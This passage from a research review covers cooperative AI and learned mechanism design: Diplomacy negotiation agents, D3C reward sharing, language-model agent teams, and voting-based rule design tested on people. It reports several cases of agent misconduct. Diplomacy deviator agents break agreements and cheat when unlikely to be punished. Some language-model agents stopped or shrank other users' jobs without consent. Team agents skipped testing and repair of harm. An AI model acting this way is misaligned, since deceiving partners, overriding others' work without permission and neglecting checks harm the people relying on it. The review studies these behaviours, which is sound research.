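Both versions enforce whatever the agents agree to. This matters because each partner in an alliance may gain by backing out. In a 2020 study by Edward Hughes and colleagues, which Gemp and colleagues summarise in their overview, agents that learned independently in simple models of economic competition failed to find alliances that would have benefited them. Once they could make contracts with one another, they learned to form alliances and enforce them.

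### Negotiation and broken promises in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and each tries to control most of its supply centres. One unit can support another, including another player's, so allies can take provinces that neither could take alone. The players negotiate and then all move at once, and they can break their promises.

Thomas Anthony and colleagues, including Tacchetti, built an agent for the no-press version of the game in 2020. A neural network first learned to imitate human players. On each turn, the agent then drew candidate moves from the network, simulated each against likely moves by the other players, and picked the best. These choices became training data for the next version of the network. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, again including Tacchetti, gave this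 agent two ways to make agreements.

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, two players can agree only on peace for the coming turn, which rules out moving into each other's provinces or supply centres. The deal takes effect if both propose it. An agent simulates the next turn and proposes peace if it estimates a better chance of winning with the deal than without it.

Under Propose-Choose, a contract specifies every move that both players will make next turn. Each player can offer one contract to each of the others, then chooses a single partner. The agents rank contracts using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each could expect without the deal, including from a deal with somebody else. Suppose one contract would raise the players' chances of winning by 4 points and 1 point, and another would raise both by 2.5. The products are 4 and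 6.25, so the agents prefer the second, which the weaker side is also more likely to accept.

In Diplomacy with binding agreements, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators. Because Diplomacy is competitive, the extra wins came at the expense of the players left out, a small example of the exclusion identified as a risk in the cooperative AI agenda.

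The researchers then let some agents break their agreements. The more sophisticated kind, the Conditional Deviator, signs a contract, assumes that its partner will honour it, and picks the move that is best for itself. It won two to three times as often as agents that kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One type of agent refuses all further deals with a player that has broken a contract. The other, the Sanctioning Agent, also tries to make the offender lose. After a breach, it chooses moves to maximise $V_i - \alpha V_j$, where $V_i$ is its own chance of winning, $V_j$ is the offender's, and $\alpha$ is 1 in the main experiments. Refusing further deals greatly reduced the Conditional Deviator's advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctions worked better, and when most players were Sanctioning Agents, the Conditional Deviator won less often than they did.

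The researchers also optimised a Learned Deviator to choose when to break its agreements with six Sanctioning Agents. It keeps its word until the immediate gain from a breach is high enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is low enough.

| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
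| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Games won, among those with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in win rate over the Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Sanctions made the agent behave almost honestly, but only because cheating rarely benefited it. It still cheated when it was likely to escape punishment, as human players often do late in the game.

The sanctions also depend on agents being willing to impose them, and punishing an offender leaves the punisher worse off. An agent that kept learning might therefore stop punishing, or start breaking contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. Enforcement is also unusually easy in this game because the contracts list permitted moves exactly and everyone sees the board, so it is always clear whether a player broke one. An agreement in ordinary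 language would leave more room for dispute.

### D3C and the price of anarchy

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), with Tacchetti as last author, describes a way for agents to learn how much of their rewards to share. Unlike contracts and sanctions, this method (decentralised, differentiable, dynamic compromise) changes the players' goals.

Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey longer, shows what such sharing could achieve. In one example, 4,000 drivers travel from S to E, through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to E take $n/100$ minutes when $n$ drivers use them. The roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

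With a new link from A to B that takes no time, everyone drives S–A–B–E. The road from S to A never takes more than 40 minutes, so it beats the 45-minute road, and the same goes for the road from B to E. The trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

The best plan would send 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes. The two congestible roads would then each carry 2,250 cars and take 22.5 minutes, for an average trip of about 64.7 minutes. Selfish drivers would not follow this plan, because those using the link would take 45 minutes and the rest 67.5.

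The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total:

$$\rho = \frac{\max_{x^* \in \text{NE}} \sum_i f_i(x^*)}{\min_x \sum_i f_i(x)}$$

where $f_i$ is player $i$'s loss, such as travel time, and NE is the set of Nash equilibria. For the 4,000 drivers it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. If all of them cared only about the average travel time, following the best plan would be an equilibrium.

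D3C moves agents partway towards this. Each agent divides its own loss among the group using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. When agents have rewards instead of losses, each shares part of its reward with others, which gives them a reason to help it. The group's total stays the same, so no outside money is needed. At the start, each agent keeps 99% for itself.

To set the weights, the agents need to know how inefficient their current course is. Computing the true price of anarchy would require both the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome. The researchers therefore consider only the small step that the agents are about to take. They prove that if the losses are positive and change smoothly enough, the price of anarchy along a sufficiently short step is, to a close approximation, at most the largest of the values

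$$\rho_i = 1 + \Delta t \,\max\left(0,\ \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i^A + \frac{\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_i^A \rVert^2}{\bar{\mu} f_i^A}\right)$$

where $f_i^A$ is agent $i$'s loss after mixing, $\Delta t$ is the step size and $\bar{\mu}$ is a constant that the user sets. The first term inside the brackets is the rate at which the agent's loss is changing. The second reflects how strongly the loss responds to the agent's own strategy. If the loss is falling fast enough to outweigh the second term, the value is 1 and the agent has no reason to change its weights. If the agent could improve a lot through its own choices and yet its loss is not falling, the others' changes are probably cancelling out its efforts.

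In practice, the agents follow a simpler rule based on the same idea. They keep their weights while their loss is falling and change them when it rises. This resembles win-stay, lose-shift, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries a random change to its weights for a while. If its results get worse, it moves its weights in the opposite direction.

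Gemp and colleagues tested D3C in five settings.

| Setting | Players | Conflict | Result with D3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braess's road network | 4 | The new link tempts everyone | Close to the best average of 65 minutes, against 80 for selfish learners |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | Each gains by defecting against the others | Price of anarchy fell to 1, against 10/9 for selfish learners |
| Trust-Your-Brother | 2 | A predator's prey can escape only if the other prey moves too, at a small cost | Total reward approached the maximum |
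| Coins | 2 | Taking the other player's coin earns 1 but costs that player 2 | Close to fully cooperative agents, with occasional relapses |
| Cleanup | 5 | Someone must clean a river so that apples grow, but only eating apples pays | Higher total and individual rewards than selfish agents |

The best average for four drivers is slightly higher than for 4,000 because so few drivers cannot split up as finely. In Cleanup, agents trained to maximise the total always ended up with two cleaning and three eating. D3C agents took turns, and all earned something.

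These results come from small games in which every agent followed the same method. D3C guarantees only that the total reward stays the same. A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite implies that no method can also guarantee all three of efficiency, voluntary participation and incentive compatibility, so the researchers aimed to satisfy these approximately. Agents must also report their rewards to one another, and one that lied could distort the sharing. An agent in a privileged position might prefer to keep its whole reward. Because the bound covers only one step ahead, the method can settle on a compromise even when a much better one exists.

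### Agents built on language models

The agents in these simulations learned by playing the same kind of game many times. Newer agents use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks, and often face group situations they haven't practised. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the older results apply only partly to these newer agents.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model, using five models from Anthropic's Claude family. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose a trade-off. Each team had one manager and eight coders.

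With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's catch rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the two weakest models, it was only about 1 and 5 points lower. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models dropped by 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its behaviour as a single agent reliably predicted how a team would behave.

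The team members shared a goal, so this was not the kind of social dilemma D3C addresses, and sharing rewards would have changed nothing. The problem was that no agent took responsibility for the work as a whole. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

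Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied something closer to a mixed-motive game, in which each agent served a different user and the users competed for a shared resource. They compared these agents with a single coordinator that served every user. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message one another and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

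Self-interest does not fully explain that shortfall, because many of these agents did nothing even for their own users. Among GPT-5.6-sol agents, the share that ever acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Communication had helped in Diplomacy, but it did not help in a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Agents could read shared patient notes even without messages, so the messages may have added little. Clearer instructions made a larger difference. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call raised the success rate of messaging teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's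 84.3%.

The best remedy for the computing budget was an extra agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value. With four or eight users, teams with such a leader did better than the coordinator. With sixteen, the leader still helped, but the team did worse than the coordinator. D3C was designed to avoid central coordination because it becomes harder as a group grows. But D3C's agents had many rounds to adjust their weights, whereas the language-model agents had to settle their priorities during a single task.

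## Rules tested on learning agents and on people

Researchers usually score a trained agent against opponents that have stopped learning. Ratings based on an equilibrium are similar, because they compare each agent with a fixed mixture of strategies. But when a tax authority or an online marketplace sets rules, people learn how the rules work and change their behaviour, so a rule that works well at first may fail later.

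Sharing a common fund equally is an example. Suppose four people have 10 coins each and can put any number of them into a fund. The fund grows by 60%, and each person gets a quarter of it. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 16 coins. But a contributed coin returns only 0.4 coins to the person who gave it, and someone who keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything ends up with 22. A test with generous players who never changed would make equal sharing look like an excellent rule, because it would miss that real players soon notice they end up with more by keeping their coins.

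### The Good Shepherd

In *The Good Shepherd* (2022), Balaguer, Köster and colleagues trained agents to set rules for players who adapt. They call the trained agent the mechanism and the other players the participants. Tacchetti is the last of the four authors.

Training consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, the mechanism stays fixed while the participants start from random strategies and adjust them step by step to increase their own payoffs:

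$$\theta_p^{t+1} = \theta_p^t + \gamma_p \nabla_{\theta_p} R_p(\theta_m, \theta_p^t)$$

Here $\theta_p^t$ is a participant's strategy at step $t$, $\theta_m$ is the mechanism's strategy, $R_p$ is the participant's payoff and $\gamma_p$ sets the size of each step. The mechanism's score is its total payoff over the whole of this learning period:

$$\bar{R}_m(\theta_m) = \sum_t R_m(\theta_m, \theta_p^t)$$

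In the outer loop, the algorithm changes $\theta_m$ to increase this total, and the inner loop restarts with new participants. A mechanism that does well only until the participants learn how it works gets a low score.

The researchers tried two ways of improving the mechanism. One calculates how a small change to it would affect every later step of the participants' learning, which requires access to their inner workings. The other, which doesn't need this access, creates 256 randomly altered versions of the mechanism, lets participants learn under each, and shifts the mechanism towards the versions that did best.

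The first tests used twelve repeated games for two players with two actions each, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. A strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In eleven games, the trained mechanism did as well as the best of several standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it did significantly better. The mechanism was itself one of the two players in these games and maximised its own payoff. Balaguer and colleagues report only that payoff, so the results show that the mechanism can steer what another player learns, but not that the other player benefits. The same skill could be used to exploit the other player, as Dafoe and colleagues had warned about cooperative skills in general.

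In the last game, the mechanism acts more like an institution, dividing a fund like the one described above among four participants with unequal endowments to maximise their average income. This is the planner perspective, whereas in D3C each agent decides how much of its own reward to share. With simulated participants, the trained mechanism produced higher incomes than equal sharing, random sharing and two kinds of proportional sharing.

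Balaguer and colleagues then tested the mechanism on 236 groups of four people, who played for real money. Each group played ten rounds under equal sharing and then ten under each of two other rules. The trained mechanism again came out ahead, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 236 groups. When people dropped out, the software made random moves for them. The researchers had to discard these moves, which made up 39% of all responses, but the remaining players had already been reacting to them. The researchers also show the human results only as a graph, without a significance test.

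### Rules chosen by vote

The researchers had chosen average income as the goal. Two related projects instead let participants vote on which rule they preferred. Both used the Public Investment Game, in which one "head" player receives 10 coins each round and three "tail" players receive the same number as each other, from 2 to 10. The fund again grows by 60%.

Three simple ways of dividing the fund correspond to well-known positions in political philosophy. The table shows what happens if the tail players have 4 coins each and contribute all of them, while the head player contributes 5, so that the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The last two columns compare the head player's total with what they would have had by contributing nothing.

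| Rule | Basis for payouts | Payout to head | Payout to each tail | Head's total after giving 5 | Head's total after giving 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of endowment contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

Only the libertarian rule gives the head player a reason to contribute, but it preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule favours the tail players as long as the head player keeps contributing, but there is less to share if the head player stops.

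In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer, Tacchetti and eight colleagues trained a neural network to find a more popular rule. They first trained simulated players to imitate recorded human play, then trained the network to win those players' votes. In the main test, 2,508 people in groups of four played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under one of the simple rules, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The trained rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it rewarded people for the fraction of their endowment that they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

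Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, with Tacchetti as last author, removed the need for rival rules during training. Their mechanism competes for votes against a copy of itself. The process starts with a random rule and repeats three steps:

1. Groups of four people play two ten-round games under the current rule and vote for the game they preferred. Because the rule is the same in both games, any difference comes from what the players did.
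2. The researchers train one model to imitate the players' contributions and another to predict their votes.
3. The mechanism plays against its copy in simulation and changes its rule to win more of the predicted votes.

After each cycle, simulated elections between all the versions show whether the mechanism is still improving. It stopped improving after seven cycles, which involved 1,656 people and cost about $40,000. Models trained on early data became steadily worse at predicting the choices of later groups, evidently because people were responding to the changes in the mechanism. This is a good reason to collect new data in every cycle.

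The researchers then recruited new participants to compare the final rule with the liberal egalitarian one. The final rule won 54.3% of the votes (reported p < 0.06), narrowly missing the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They do not report how many people voted. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this line of research, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) call the rule more popular than strong baselines, which is more than this result can support. HCMD-zero's efficiency is stronger evidence in its favour. It produced a rule much like that of Democratic AI, including the harsh treatment of low contributors, using about a quarter as many games (1,242 compared with 4,809).

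### Auctions, networks, shared resources and stand-ins

Auction designers can sometimes prove that honest bidding is best. The standard method for selling several items at once, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, gives the items to those who value them most and charges each bidder for the value that the others lose because of that bidder's presence. With a single item, this charge is the second-highest bid. Bidders may pay a lot, which is a drawback when, for example, a government wants to allocate radio frequencies well and doesn't need the money. Tacchetti, Strouse and colleagues (2019), in *A Neural Architecture for Designing Truthful and Efficient Auctions*, trained a network to return some of it. Each bidder's refund depends only on the other bids, so nobody can increase their refund by lying, whatever the network computes. In simulated auctions, bidders paid at least 60% less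 than under VCG. Unlike VCG, the method assumes that bidders' valuations come from a fixed distribution, and it cannot guarantee that the auctioneer will never lose money, though this happened rarely or never in the tests. No people took part and the simulated bidders did not learn, so the case for honest bidding depends on the proof. Researchers still mostly judge learned auctions by their economic outputs, according to *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026), which proposes examining the networks' internal workings as well.

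A planner can also influence who interacts with whom. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues placed groups of 16 people in a network for 15 rounds. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. Between rounds, a trained planner suggested links to make or break, and the players could refuse. Cooperation began at about 70% in all conditions. In the 13 groups with the planner it ended at 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in fixed networks and 61.2% under an older method that separates defectors from cooperators. The trained planner instead suggested moving defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. A simple hand-written planner that copied this pattern did about equally well with another 224 people, which suggests that the pattern explains why the trained one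 worked. Defectors still earned more than cooperators on average, so immediate financial incentives do not explain the rise in cooperation.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which a planner allocates units from an exhaustible common pool to four players. The players keep some units and return the rest, and each returned unit grows by 40%. When the planner gave everyone equal amounts, players returned too little and the pool usually ran out. When it allocated units in proportion to past returns, anyone who once returned nothing got nothing from then on, and no game ended with all four players still active. A trained planner, tested on 40 groups, produced about 150% more income for the players than the best of these simple rules. It cut off players who returned nothing, typically for one to five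 rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The researchers also wrote a simple rule that approximates the trained planner. It allocates units almost in proportion to past returns until the pool is nearly full, then shares them more equally. An improved version of the trained planner earned players slightly more than this rule, but players preferred the rule and found it fairer. The comparison was not quite even, because the instructions explained how the rule worked but gave only the trained planner's goal.

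Language models may provide more flexible simulated participants. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, with Tacchetti as last author) used records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, the group criticised it, and the model revised it. The researchers fine-tuned two other models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critique a particular person would have written. They judged these stand-ins mainly by whether their critiques led to an equally acceptable final statement, since a good representative need not use the same words. When the fine-tuned models replaced a whole group's critiques, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. But both the predictions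 and a second set of judgements came from other models, and the researchers acknowledge that only people can confirm whether a model represents them well. A poor stand-in for a lone dissenter might also score as well as a good one, because the model that revised the statements tended to disregard unusual critiques.

### Limits of the human experiments

In the studies with groups of players, people made choices for real money and were affected by one another's decisions, so the results are reasonably good evidence about which rule worked better in a particular game. But the stakes were small. Democratic AI paid people up to £8 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes, and participants in the network study earned $11.79 on average. Players received their wealth at random and had it for less than an hour. People may feel differently about redistributing money they have earned or need to live on.

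The participants were also people who sign up for online studies. Those in Democratic AI and the common-pool study lived in Britain or the United States, and the common-pool researchers say they do not know whether their results hold elsewhere. Their study partly answers the concern about short games. In an extra experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, and players' income rose from the first game to the third under the trained planner but fell under proportional allocation. However, all three games took place in a single session.

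In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues discuss a circular problem in training with simulated players. Designers need a good model of human behaviour to find a good rule, but they don't know how people will behave under that rule until somebody tries it. HCMD-zero addresses this by returning to real people in every cycle. In the common-pool study, the simulated players correctly predicted how people would respond to the simple approximation, although their training data contained no games played under it. This is encouraging, but the study tested the new rule only in the same game. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitation may fail when a whole group shifts to a different equilibrium, as when telephones became worth having once enough other people had one. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) treats as an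 open question whether a learned allocation rule can sustain cooperation when people exchange resources only with their neighbours.

Simulated players may also be too easy to influence. In *The Good Shepherd*, each learning step only improves a player's payoff under the current mechanism, whereas a strategic person might accept a loss now to get a better rule later. The review acknowledges that a determined participant might be able to disrupt a learned rule, and that people who know their choices will be used as training data may try to sway the result.

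Koster and colleagues accept the old objection that judging a rule by votes could let a majority harm a minority. They argue that the problem is less serious for redistribution, because in real societies the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, and they suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective. In their game, the rich minority also had some power because it could withhold its contributions, though a minority with little to contribute would not have this power. When the researchers trained a rule on simulated players who only maximised their income, it paid mostly the tail players whenever endowments were unequal. Head players soon stopped contributing, everyone lost out, and 57.2% of 736 voters preferred the rule trained on imitations of people.

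A vote between two rules doesn't show how strongly people prefer one or whether they find either acceptable. The trained rule won 54.5% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule overall, but its share was 64.5% when everyone had the same endowment and 47.4% in the most unequal games, where there was no reliable preference either way. In pilot tests, the best predictor of people's votes was their payout relative to their endowment, so the votes may largely reflect how well each person did and only partly their views on fairness. The 2025 review acknowledges that training on votes captures a limited form of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership.

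Koster and colleagues see the method as a way to develop policies that elected representatives could then choose to implement. They also reject the idea that their results support government by AI. It is unclear how the public would react to a policy designed this way. In one experiment, 62.4% of 244 players preferred the trained rule to human referees who had practised for about an hour, but the players did not know which was which. The researchers note that some might have chosen the humans if they had known.

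Testing unfinished rules on real people could also harm them. HCMD-zero begins with a random rule, which does participants little harm in a game played for coins but would be unacceptable for taxes or benefits. Balaguer and colleagues say their method suits only situations where such experiments are safe. For real problems, they suggest excluding harmful rules in advance, for example by starting with a rule trained on simulated data.
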